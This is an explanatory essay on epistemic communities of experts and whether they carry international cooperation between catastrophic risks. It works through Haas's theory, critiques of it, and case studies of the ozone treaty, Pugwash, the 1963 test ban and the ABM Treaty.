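# Expert communities and cooperation across catastrophic risks: nuclear weapons, ozone, climate, biosecurity and AI

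## What is an epistemic community?

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, which shields life on land from ultraviolet light. Diplomats could not check this claim on their own, because it depended on chemical reactions high in the atmosphere and on ozone losses that would take decades to build up. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1995), which gave Molina and Rowland a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, credited the science with making the later bans possible.

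Political scientists define an epistemic community as a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what to do about it, and whom governments consult when they are unsure where their own interests lie. Nuclear weapons, climate change, dangerous pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) all create that uncertainty. Some of the experts on these dangers know one another, and a few work on more than one danger. It is an open question whether they can help extend cooperation between rival states from one danger to another, or whether they share only a vocabulary and some funders. Answering it requires a definition narrow enough to exclude some groups.

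### Haas's definition

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. His *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* (Haas, 1992) describes an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose knowledge gives them authority on policy in that domain. The members may come from several disciplines, but they must have four things in common.

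Members of an epistemic community share values, which give them a reason to act. In the ozone case, the value was roughly that governments should restrain a profitable industry to protect people from later harm. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), a case study in the same issue, includes an interview with a scientist at a non-governmental organisation who called the other side "Martians" with a different standard of values.

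Members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs, which are beliefs about what produces a problem and which action would reduce it. The ozone scientists held that CFCs drift upward intact, that ultraviolet light splits them, and that the freed chlorine destroys ozone. From this it follows that lower emissions mean less damage, which is the conclusion a minister can use.

Members of an epistemic community share standards of validity, which means they agree on how to tell a good claim from a bad one, and they set those standards themselves. In April 1987, five months before the Montreal Protocol was signed, scientists met at Würzburg in West Germany to compare what their models predicted under various limits on CFCs. *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987), a paper that the United Nations Environment Programme circulated to the treaty's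 negotiators, reported that the models gave similar ozone depletion for a given limit, "within acceptable limits". It was up to people who understood the models to judge how much disagreement was acceptable.

Members also share a policy enterprise, meaning that they apply their expertise to a common set of practical problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it. The ozone group gathered findings, took them to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both work out their policies. A chemist who only published on ozone might have shared the group's values, causal beliefs and standards of proof and still not have belonged to the community.

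The definition does not require the experts to be right or certain. Haas states that these communities supply consensual knowledge, which is accepted belief and may turn out to be false. Governments agreed on a strong Montreal Protocol even though the science was uncertain. Benedick (2005), a former senior American negotiator of the treaty, told the US Senate that models at the time predicted no global depletion at existing emission levels for at least twenty years, and that most scientists regarded the seasonal hole over Antarctica as an anomaly.

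### The withdrawal test

Most groups that bring expertise to a policy debate are not epistemic communities. Haas distinguishes them by what their members would do if evidence turned up against their causal beliefs. An epistemic community would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. *Epistemic Communities*, a research review by Dunlop (2011), cites an earlier wording by Haas, from 1990, in which the experts would "retract their advice or suspend judgement". Dunlop explains that the members first argue the matter out by their own standards of validity, often fiercely, and may reach a revised consensus. They stop advising only if they cannot settle it.

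M. J. Peterson's study of whaling in the 1992 issue illustrates the difference by separating the cetologists (scientists who study whales) from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against it. Suppose new surveys had shown that whale stocks recovered much faster than the cetologists believed. Under Haas's test, the cetologists would have had to withdraw their advice on catches until they understood why. But the managers wanted to sell whale products and many environmentalists wanted the killing to end, and neither aim depended on how fast the stocks recovered.

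Haas set out the differences in a pair of grids, which combine as follows.

| Group | Causal beliefs | Values | Knowledge base | Common interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Consensual | Yes |
| Interest group or social movement | Not shared | Shared | Disputed or absent | Yes |
| Discipline or profession | Shared | Not shared | Consensual | No |
| Coalition of bureaucrats | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Yes |
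| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | No |

A profession does not qualify as an epistemic community because its members don't share the same values. Economists have common training and methods, but they want different things from policy. Haas allows that a subgroup such as the Keynesians may form an epistemic community if they work steadily on projects that express their own views. An agency does not qualify because it operates largely to protect its mission and budget, though individual officials can belong. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the members according to Haas, lists Richard Benedick and John Negroponte of the US State Department alongside Molina, Rowland and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey. The grids also separate these groups more sharply than Haas does in his text, where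 he concedes near the end of the essay that a profession or a coalition of bureaucrats may have a policy enterprise too.

The withdrawal test is hypothetical. One can observe its result only when contrary evidence arrives, and in many fields it has not arrived, or the experts dispute that it has. Haas's own examples are suggestive at best. He mentions atmospheric scientists who stood by their findings against the immediate economic needs of the company that employed them, and the US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. These examples show individuals putting evidence ahead of convenience, not a whole community falling silent. International commodity agreements come closer, since a new consensus emerged that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and attempts at coordination collapsed. But the decision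 to drop those attempts belonged to governments, and Haas's brief account does not show what the experts did.

Haas also observes that the ties among members give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and make them less likely to recant later. If so, the cohesion that turns a set of experts into a community also makes less likely the behaviour that is supposed to distinguish it from a lobby. The test probably works much better as a standard for judging a group than as a prediction of how its members will behave.

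### Where the idea came from, and who can belong

The term predates Haas's work. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) traces the idea to Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 about "thought collectives", groups that share a style of thinking. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn described scientific communities whose members work within a paradigm, a set of beliefs and methods that determines what counts as good research. The sociologist Burkart Holzner coined the term "epistemic community" in 1968, and Ernst Haas, Peter's father, brought the concept into the study of international relations to understand groups of scientists.

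John Ruggie, a student of Ernst Haas, gave the term "epistemic community" a broad meaning in 1975. He borrowed the word *episteme* from the French philosopher Michel Foucault for a dominant way of looking at social reality, and defined an epistemic community as the set of roles that grow up around an episteme. The members of such a community are hard to list. Peter Haas deliberately used the term less abstractly, for "a concrete collection of individuals", usually a fairly small one, whose beliefs and movements a researcher can trace.

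Ernst Haas and his son Peter differed on how epistemic communities test their claims. Ernst Haas thought that the communities accept tests against a reality outside themselves, and he hoped to show that collective decisions grow more rational over time. Peter Haas was more sceptical of universal standards and settled for tests that the members set themselves. On his view, outsiders may well agree that the experts have standards but be unable to apply them, so a government that takes the experts' advice is partly taking it on trust.

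The 1992 special issue applied the concept to trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, ozone and food aid. It also covered banking regulators and the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, but Haas classed these two groups as only "epistemic-like". Cross, summarising the issue two decades later, calls the economists an epistemic community without that reservation. Such loose use of the term is common. Dunlop counted 638 works across 54 disciplines that cite Haas's essay, and found that few of them check a group against the four criteria. Most use the term as a metaphor for any experts who give policy advice. A claim that a group of researchers forms an epistemic community therefore needs separate evidence on values, causal beliefs, standards and policy aims, because expertise and a role in policymaking are not enough to establish it.

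Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists. Haas includes people from any discipline or profession if they have a strong enough claim to knowledge that society values. Cross complains that later scholars nevertheless mostly studied scientists, economists and environmentalists. The exceptions she cites include studies of European diplomats and of religious figures in South Africa and Northern Ireland.

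A community may also be national or transnational. The arms control experts in Emanuel Adler's contribution to the 1992 issue were American, and their ideas still fed into the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. Haas expects a transnational community to have more sustained and intense influence because its members can work on several governments at once, though critics doubt this influence. Separate national communities can divide states as well as bring them together. Dunlop studied growth hormones in farming and found that experts in the European Union and the United States read the same evidence differently, and each side then used its experts' reading to justify a different policy.

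### Carrying cooperation from one danger to another

Haas's theory concerns one domain at a time. Experts get their authority from recognised competence in that domain, and Haas adds that a shared reluctance to take up policy agendas outside their common enterprise helps hold the community together. People and ideas about treaties do move between subjects, although the theory would not lead us to expect ozone chemists to have much to offer on pandemics. Carry-over is cooperation on one danger that begins, or becomes easier, because of ties that experts formed while working on another. It could happen in three ways.

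The simplest connection between expert communities is that the same people move from one danger to another. Robert Watson, a NASA physicist on the chart of the ozone community, later chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. People who move this way bring their contacts, their standards of proof and a sense of what negotiators can absorb. They may also bring their values. Most of their causal beliefs do not apply to the new field, because knowing how chlorine destroys ozone does not explain how a virus might escape from a laboratory or how people might lose control of an AI system. Until they learn the new field's causal beliefs, they can rely only on their reputation from the old one.

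People can copy an institutional design with or without help from those who created it. Haas gives the example of Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied its safety rules for tankers to offshore rigs. Copying saves time and gives negotiators a familiar starting point, but it also carries a risk. Haas reports a finding from cognitive psychology that people facing a new problem reach for procedures they used on a similar one and tend to overlook whatever does not fit. An inspection scheme that suits missile silos, which don't move and which satellites can photograph, may work poorly for software.

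Experts can also use the trust and access they gained on one subject to work on another. For example, an American and a Chinese physicist may have discussed nuclear warheads for ten years. Each knows that the other does not leak, and each can get a memo to a minister. If they use that relationship to start a conversation about AI, carry-over has occurred, even though neither is an AI expert and no treaty text has been exchanged. This form of carry-over is the hardest to document because the evidence is who telephoned whom, but it may be the most valuable where two governments have few other ways to communicate.

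In each case, the new cooperation must exist, and there must be some reason to think it would have come later or been weaker without the old ties. It is not enough that two groups both speak of "catastrophic risk" or receive grants from the same foundation.

### Track II and Track 1.5 dialogues

Experts from rival states need somewhere to form such ties, and official negotiations rarely provide it. Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. In a Track II dialogue, non-officials from rival states meet to discuss policy. They are typically scholars, scientists, retired military officers and former officials. A Track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. The best-known example of Track II is the Pugwash conferences, which have brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have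 followed a similar pattern since 2023, with meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists.

Both formats are attractive because nobody in the room can commit a government. Participants can suggest a proposal, or admit a flaw in one they favour, without making a concession that the other side can hold them to. Afterwards they brief people at home, and useful ideas reach officials that way. Ideas reach government more directly when officials attend, but the conversation also tends to be more guarded, because the other side will listen to serving officials for hints of policy, whatever capacity they were invited in.

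The people who attend a Track II dialogue may or may not be an epistemic community. They can meet every year for a decade without agreeing on what causes the problem. Haas does not require a community's members to meet formally, since ideas also spread through journals, joint research and informal contact. He takes it as strong evidence of a transnational community when people in different countries work together towards a common policy with no material interest binding them. That evidence is harder to interpret in a Track II dialogue, because a government may have influenced who attends, and a scientist may be there partly to pass on what officials at home would like the other side to hear.

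## How are experts supposed to change state policy, and how could one tell?

Meetings among experts affect policy only if some government then does something it would not otherwise have done. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Haas (1992) explains how this is supposed to happen. The process begins with officials who do not know where their country's interest lies and ends with several countries following similar policies. Historians can look for evidence of each step, but they also have to rule out explanations in which the experts made no difference.

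### From uncertainty to policy

Haas argues that politicians need experts when they are uncertain how a physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it. They don't need a scientist to guess what a rival intends, because they have rules of thumb for that. His examples of problems that call for experts include the ozone layer, where the consequences of acting were many and hard to estimate, and the avoidance of nuclear war, where each side's success depends on what the other side chooses.

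Officials do not always notice how little they understand. Haas thinks it often takes a crisis or shock to break their habits. After a shock, leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which course will keep them in power, and their ministries' usual procedures may stop working. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves, when newspapers report a scientific finding that alarms both voters and ministers.

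The officials then ask for an interpretation, since raw data would be of little use to them. Experts can explain what causes the problem, who would gain and lose from a ban, and how a measure in one field might harm another. This may change what the government thinks it wants. Experts can tell officials where the national interest lies, or describe the problem so that officials work it out for themselves. For example, a finance ministry that saw limits on a chemical only as a cost to manufacturers might start to count the hospital bills that the limits would prevent.

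Experts also influence which options a government considers. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Most organisations stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. Experts who can rule out unworkable options therefore have a good deal of influence, even though the minister makes the final choice.

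Members of the community then take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and the secretariats of international organisations, where they can give advice without waiting to be asked. Haas expects a group with such posts to keep its influence until a later crisis casts doubt on its advice. Officials whom the experts have persuaded in turn persuade officials in other states, and the same ideas can spread through an international organisation to its members. Haas argues that the resulting cooperation may last even after the states that first backed it have lost the power to compel the others.

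The closing essay of the same special issue, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (Adler and Haas, 1992), describes the process as a kind of evolution with four stages. Experts develop a new understanding of a problem and a policy based on it (innovation). The idea spreads between countries (diffusion), governments choose it over its competitors (selection), and institutions keep it in use (persistence). The order can vary, and *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) places political selection before diffusion in the case of nuclear arms control. Adler and Haas add that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped to create. This makes the theory harder to test, because evidence that a powerful state pushed for a treaty does not by itself count against expert influence.

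Haas did not claim that the process usually runs to completion. He acknowledged that earlier studies of scientists in American policymaking had found only slight and passing influence. He also noted that states often react differently to the same expert consensus, citing a comparison of how American and British regulators assessed the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. Later researchers therefore tried to work out when experts succeed.

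### When experts are more likely to succeed

Cross condensed the findings of this research into a table of conditions for expert influence, building on an earlier summary by the political scientist Anthony Zito. The first condition is uncertainty among officials, and the others concern the experts' position, the competition they face and the subject.

Experts have more influence when they can reach all the senior decision-makers whose agreement a policy needs. They also have more influence early, because it is easier to shape the terms of a debate than to change a decision once ministers and lobbies have taken sides. Zito, who studied acid rain policy in the European Union, similarly concluded that experts were most likely to have influence while nobody yet knew what a change would cost.

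Experts are more persuasive when they have respected quantitative data, and those who study natural systems seem to have an easier time than those who study social ones. A measurement of chlorine in the stratosphere is harder to dispute than a judgement about how a foreign leader thinks. Experts are also more persuasive when their aims fit the norms of existing institutions, since officials prefer solutions that do not disrupt much else. Finally, it helps if rival networks are less cohesive or less sure of what they want.

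These conditions are useful, but some are ambiguous evidence of influence. A government controls who gets access to its ministers, and it might have adopted a proposal that fits its existing norms anyway, so experts with no influence could still appear to succeed under both conditions. Early timing and good data are less ambiguous, because a government that has already made up its mind has less need of either.

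Cross adds her own hypothesis that the more internally cohesive a community is, the more influence it is likely to have. She proposes measuring cohesion by how the members were selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. A group need not score highly on all four. She points to senior military officials in the European Union, who often stay away from a meeting and send their deputies to read out their national instructions when they expect those instructions to clash with an existing consensus.

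The example shows that cohesion can affect how officials behave, but not that cohesive groups win more often. Adler's arms controllers were several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals, which suggests that a community may not need much unity. Because a group that has just won a policy argument tends to look united, a fair test would have to measure cohesion before anyone knew the outcome.

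Cross also disagrees with Haas about shocks. In her view, uncertainty is normal in international politics, and more of it does not necessarily give experts more influence. A crisis may lead officials to seek advice, but they often listen to people who were already well known. For example, she credits scientists' agreement that a microbe caused cholera, rather than a new crisis, with making international sanitary guidelines possible in the 1890s.

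### Objections and replies

David Toke, in a 1999 article, and Ronald Krebs both argued that accounts of epistemic communities take for granted that experts have access to decision-makers. In Dunlop's summary, Toke complained that Haas gives experts too much credit for influencing policy, and interest groups and social movements too little. Krebs accepted that experts might dominate decisions about the effects of pollution or the details of using military force, but doubted that leaders rely on them for basic questions of international politics. On his view, a government might consult a physicist about whether it could detect a rival's secret weapons test, but not about whether to trust the rival.

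Cross replies that many experts already work inside government and so have access. Governments also consult outside experts, as when the European Commission appoints panels of "wise men". She quotes William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, who studied trade in services for the 1992 issue and argued that the members' views matter, not where they work. This is an adequate reply about access, but it does not show that leaders follow the advice on basic questions. It also leaves open the possibility that governments appoint people who will tell them what they want to hear.

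Dunlop, replying to Toke in 2000, accepted that he had found a real weakness. Toke attributed it to a positivist dogma, roughly an undue faith in objective scientific knowledge. Dunlop thought this misread Haas, and attributed the weakness to a lack of theoretical refinement and rigorous testing. Her reply does not refute Toke's main complaint, which researchers still have to check case by case.

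Krebs also asked whether experts might be serving themselves, by seeking promotion or prestige, or expressing their own country's culture and strategic interests in professional language. Haas expects shared values and causal beliefs to outweigh such pressures, and Cross argues that experts whose policy goals come from some other motive lose their authority. Neither argument shows how often real groups resist these pressures. Dunlop reports a 2007 survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union by Mitchell and colleagues, who found that the scientists' position on the left-right spectrum and their national setting both affected their policy preferences. The scientists may still be sincere, but agreement among experts from one country is weak evidence that their expertise produced it. Advice is stronger evidence of the influence of expertise when it harms the expert's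 employer or contradicts their government's position.

James Sebenius, in a commentary in the 1992 issue, raised a different problem. The people who share an epistemic community's beliefs form what he called its natural coalition, which is seldom large enough to carry a policy. To build a winning coalition, the experts have to bargain with people who do not share their beliefs, and any success may then owe more to those deals than to the experts' knowledge. Dunlop largely agrees, and says that expert knowledge may have its full effect only with help from groups that are better at politics.

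Haas can accept much of this, because he lists coalition-building among the things experts do for governments. The remaining disagreement is about whether the other side changes its position because its officials come to see the problem differently or because they get something for agreeing. A researcher can sometimes tell which. If a delegation accepts a limit on some chemical in return for aid, and its internal papers still dismiss the science, the aid probably made the difference. Many treaties will involve both persuasion and bargaining, and credit has to be divided between them.

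Dunlop's own objection is that Haas does not say which of the four criteria in his definition explains what the experts want or why anyone listens. Two groups might have the same causal beliefs and recommend opposite policies because their values differ. The best available reply is that Haas treats causal beliefs and standards of validity as indispensable, as his withdrawal test implies. This explains where the group's authority comes from, but not what convinced a particular minister, who may have liked the group's values and paid little attention to its models.

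Dunlop later suggested making the question more manageable by separating the means of a policy, the knowledge that informs it, from the ends it serves. A government may have settled its ends and want help only with means, or it may be unsure of both. She also argues that researchers should measure influence by what decision-makers learned rather than by whether a treaty followed, because Haas's successful cases were extreme. This is sensible advice for studying experts in general, but carry-over requires actual cooperation, so a case in which an official learns a great deal and then changes nothing doesn't count.

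### Why selection is the hard problem

A close match between scientists' advice and a later law does not by itself show that the advice changed policy, because governments can choose their advisers. If ministers already want to restrict a chemical, they may appoint scientists who favour restrictions. The ministers' preference then explains both the choice of scientists and the law.

Haas observed that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen for political reasons, and that they can spread the blame if it goes wrong. The 1992 issue drew on two bodies of theory that disagree about how common this is. Organisation theorists assume that officials in difficulty defer to people with credible technical advice, while the political literature assumes that leaders defer only to advice that serves ends they already have.

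There are clear examples of the second pattern. Dunlop calls some epistemic communities "governmental" because decision-makers chose their members to support a decision or to calm debate over an emotive issue. One example is the Delors Committee, whose members gave leaders who already wanted European monetary union the technical means to achieve it. She also cites the British and American economists whom officials brought together to help them move away from unregulated free trade after the Second World War. In both cases the experts may have strongly influenced how the policy worked, but they had much less influence on the decision to pursue it.

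A government that dislikes one group's advice can sometimes turn to another. In *The Development of a Counter-Epistemic Community*, Youde (2005) examined South Africa's open challenge to the international approach to controlling AIDS, which was puzzling because the country stood to gain a great deal from that approach. Youde identified a second group of experts who understood the disease in a fundamentally different way and gave very different policy advice. When rival groups exist, a researcher has to explain why officials listened to one and ignored the other, and the reason may not be the quality of the science.

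Haas points out that experts whom leaders call in for political reasons can still influence policy, sometimes imposing their own views and taking it in a direction the leaders did not intend. Dunlop found a more gradual version of this in her study of growth hormones in farming. European Commission officials began by using their experts in a calculating way, but over time took on more of the experts' outlook. A researcher can therefore test for influence by comparing what a government wanted when it chose its advisers with what it wanted later. If its aims did not change, there is little reason to credit the advisers with more than the details of the policy.

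### A test for the later cases

Haas uses process tracing, which means following who learned what, when they learned it, and what they then did. He suggests identifying members of an expert community from the names that recur on lists of delegates and among the people who brief diplomats or draft background reports. Their early publications, speeches and testimony show what they believed before they had influence. The researcher then looks for their effect on particular officials, and asks which other plausible policies the government dropped as a result.

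Two comparisons make this more rigorous. Researchers can compare countries where the community was active with similar countries where it was not. The countries need to be similar because those that fund a lot of research on a danger may also be the ones whose voters already worry about it. Researchers can also compare what officials believed before and after they met the experts. This works only if the researchers identify the first contact, which may have been a conference or an article years before any official appointment. To test a claim of carry-over, researchers also need to compare experts who already knew each other from work on another danger with experts who did not.

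Even a clear spread of policy from country to country is, by itself, weak evidence that experts caused it. Gilardi's *Transnational diffusion* distinguishes four ways policies spread: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Only learning closely resembles what Haas describes. The main rival explanations should leave different evidence.

| Rival explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
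|---|---|---|
| State power | Weaker states adopt a policy after a stronger state threatens or pays them, while their officials' beliefs stay the same | States adopt the policy without pressure, or keep it after the stronger state loses interest |
| Domestic or industrial interest | A government acts once its firms or voters stand to gain, for example when a manufacturer has a substitute to sell | A government acts against a well-organised industry and gains little support at home |
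| A shock that everyone saw | States respond at about the same time and in similar ways, whether or not they have expert advisers | States that saw the same event respond differently, in line with the advice they received |

Several of these explanations can be partly true at once. A shock may create demand for action, experts may supply the particular policy, and a powerful state may then push others to accept it. Experts made a difference if the policy would have come later, been weaker or taken a different form without them. It is usually easier to show that experts affected the form of a policy than that nothing would have happened without them.

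Suppose patients in four neighbouring countries, A, B, C and D, have infections that a common antibiotic no longer cures. An international network of microbiologists blames the routine use of the antibiotic in chicken feed and recommends that farmers give it only to sick birds. Members of the network sit on advisory committees in A and B, but not in C or D. Within two years A, B and C adopt the recommended rule, but D does not.

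The files give weaker evidence of the experts' influence than a simple count of countries does. Both countries with members on committees adopted the rule, and only one of the other two did. But in A, the health ministry had drafted the rule a year before it appointed its committee, so it may simply have chosen scientists who agreed. (If the official who wrote the draft got the idea from the network's articles, the experts did influence A.) C adopted the rule because A, which buys most of C's chicken, threatened to turn away meat from farms that did not follow it. C acted a week after the threat, while its officials still thought the science was weak.

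B provides the strongest evidence that experts changed policy. Its ministry first blamed imported chicken, planned to ban it, and expected the committee to approve. But the committee's members showed that the resistant bacteria came from B's own farms, and the minutes record officials giving up the import ban in favour of the feed rule. B's farmers opposed the rule, and no stronger state had asked for it. The outbreak cannot explain the choice either, because B first planned a different policy in response, and D, which suffered just as badly, only told people to cook their chicken properly. The microbiologists probably did change B's policy, though a memo showing that the finance ministry had wanted an excuse to keep cheap imports coming would make that conclusion much weaker.

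## Did Pugwash and other scientists' networks bring about nuclear arms control?

In 1995 the Pugwash conferences and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, their secretary general for many years, shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international politics. Participants and some historians credit those efforts with helping to produce treaties. Showing this requires evidence that officials learned something from the scientists and then acted on it. Such evidence is most likely to be found in the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and a 1986 project in which American seismologists took their instruments to a Soviet test site.

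### How Pugwash worked

In March 1954 Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, was far more powerful than expected. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto that urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting.

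*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the organisation that followed. A Continuing Committee of five people, later nine, chose the topics and invited scientists as individuals to talk in private. Afterwards the organisers published a statement of the main findings and recommendations. They also sent the proceedings, and from 1959 a quarterly newsletter, to past participants, heads of state and other interested people, about 850 copies in all. According to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), Pugwash had no members; a scientist became a "Pugwashite" by attending one conference and might never be invited again.

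Pugwash probably reached governments more through personal contacts than through its published statements. Its leaders wanted contact between scientific and political elites, so the senior American and British participants tried to include scientists with friends in the establishment, who could pass on ideas discreetly at home. By the early 1960s, senior policymakers were attending too. Rotblat noted in about 1967 that Pugwash had become an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up.

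The conferences grew from 22 participants in 1957 to 175 in London in 1962. From 1964, study groups examined narrower subjects, including European security and biological weapons. By then the organisers had broken with Eaton, whose anti-war activities looked pro-Soviet to many Americans. In the 1960s the host country's national academy of sciences usually paid for the conference, which made the finances steadier. But in several countries the academy also handled relations between the scientists and the government.

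### Whom did the delegates represent?

Historians who have worked in national archives dispute Rotblat's claim that Pugwash scientists represented "nobody but ourselves", especially for those from communist states. Kraft and colleagues report that Chinese and Czechoslovak officials vetted delegates for political reliability, gave them instructions and goals, and questioned them on their return. Gordon Barrett, who studied the Chinese delegates, concluded that their government used the conferences to improve its image and obscure its nuclear ambitions. China stopped attending in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test.

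The historian John Krige, reviewing this research in Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues' *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019), objects that Western delegates did not act independently of their governments either. He gives the example of Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to the American president, who did not need to be told what to say at Pugwash because he could be relied on to present the views under discussion in Washington. In the early 1960s, the US State Department also barred advisers to the government's arms control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

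Agreement at a Pugwash conference is therefore poor evidence that the delegates had reached the same conclusion independently. But delegates directed by their governments could still influence them. Officials who question a returning delegate want to know what the other side said, and they are more likely to believe someone they vetted than a dissident. Rotblat himself was an outsider whom the British government regarded with suspicion. Useful evidence of influence would be a case in which a delegate came home with a view his government had not given him and officials then adopted it.

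Pugwash scientists did not all share causal beliefs either. In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates started from nuclear deterrence, the idea that a state will not attack if it expects devastating retaliation. Some Japanese delegates thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the Russell-Einstein manifesto. Kraft and colleagues consider Pugwash closer to an international non-governmental organisation than to an epistemic community in Haas's sense. If Pugwash affected policy, it probably did so by giving members of such a community a place to meet people who did not yet agree with them.

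### The test ban of 1963

The test ban negotiations gave scientists an unusually direct role. In 1957 American and Soviet diplomats both suggested a ban on nuclear tests as a first step towards disarmament. The Americans insisted on a way to catch cheating, and wanted scientists from both sides to work out the details before any political talks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, called this a delaying tactic, but agreed in May 1958 after a letter from President Eisenhower. The physicist and historian Kai-Henrik Barth used the verbatim records to follow what happened next in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*.

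In July and August 1958 experts from four communist and four Western countries held thirty sessions in Geneva. They agreed that a monitoring system was technically feasible, and negotiations on a treaty began that October. Underground explosions were the hardest to detect, and the experts had data from only one, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Data from new American tests that autumn led American seismologists to conclude that small explosions would be considerably harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought.

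In November and December 1959, Soviet, American and British scientists met again to examine the new evidence and disagreed about almost everything. The Soviet experts said the American seismograph distorted the signals. The Americans presented a theory that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavern would weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet scientists replied that a cavern would make essentially no difference or might even strengthen the signal.

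The most consequential dispute was over the formula for the seismic magnitude, M, produced by an explosion of a given yield in kilotons, Y. The Americans fitted the data with M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes and preferred M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but diverge for smaller explosions. At one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2.

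That gap mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The experts of 1958 had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year would be larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually reduced their estimate to 3,000. Monitors would have to pick out a secret test from these earthquakes, so the American figures made a ban on underground tests look much harder to enforce.

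Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American scientists' instructions did not tell them to emphasise disagreement. Yet every scientist's position matched his nationality. The American physicists Albert Latter and Hans Bethe disagreed about whether a test ban was desirable, but both defended the cavern theory. This counts against the expectation that shared scientific training will overcome political division. The scientists had the same data and cited the same authorities on earthquake magnitude, but had no agreed standard for deciding which measurements to keep.

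These were official delegations, so their failure was not Pugwash's, but it does count against a belief Pugwash relied on. Eugene Rabinowitch, a member of Pugwash's first Continuing Committee, had hoped after the 1958 meeting that scientists from all countries could find a common language and an agreed solution once an international problem was put in scientific terms.

Barth attributes the renewed effort to reach an agreement to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground if the radioactive debris stayed within their own territory (*The first nuclear test ban treaty*, Physics Today, 2009). Their scientists affected the form of the treaty by failing to agree on how to detect underground tests, which the governments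 left out of the ban.

The case is stronger for the scientists who had warned the public about fallout. Pugwash was an early forum for discussing its dangers, and Krige points out that even the US State Department's short history of the treaty links its origins to public concern about fallout. A treaty that moved tests underground was a sensible response to that concern, but it would also be expected if governments simply could not solve the detection problem. The missile crisis helps explain the treaty's timing, but not which of these reasons determined its terms.

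Barth later gave Pugwash more credit. According to Kraft and Sachse, he wrote in 2006 that it had generated ideas that shaped foreign policy decisions, especially on the 1963 treaty and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The more general claim that Pugwash kept people talking is easier to accept, but it doesn't show that Pugwash brought about the treaties, because a government can listen to its scientists for years and still sign a treaty because a crisis frightened its leaders.

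### How Americans came to argue against missile defence

Adler's account of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty begins with a group of American strategists and scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union had never fought a nuclear war, so nobody could learn from experience how one might start. Leaders had to rely on theories and abstract models, which gave the people who built them unusual authority. The American government adopted their ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union.

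The central idea was that defending one's own country against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose two rivals are each deterred because the other could survive an attack and strike back. If one builds a system to shoot down incoming missiles, the other has to worry that, after a surprise attack, its few remaining missiles would not get through. It may build more missiles to overwhelm the defence, and in a crisis it may be tempted to fire first, while it still has its whole force. On this reasoning, both countries are safer if neither has much of a defence.

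The Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not at first accept the case for limiting missile defence. Evangelista and colleagues report that the Americans worked hard to persuade them that limits would preserve each side's ability to retaliate. Soviet leaders also needed persuading. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected it. Five years later his government signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

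Haas's theory would lead us to look for a change of this kind. Kraft and Sachse report that Adler described Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which people made and maintained connections. Bernd Kubbig, who studied its part in the ABM Treaty, called its scientists "icebreakers". Both descriptions are plausible, but neither identifies a Soviet official who changed his mind after hearing from a scientist. At the summit, McNamara could put the argument to the premier directly, so the idea could have come from American experts without Pugwash.

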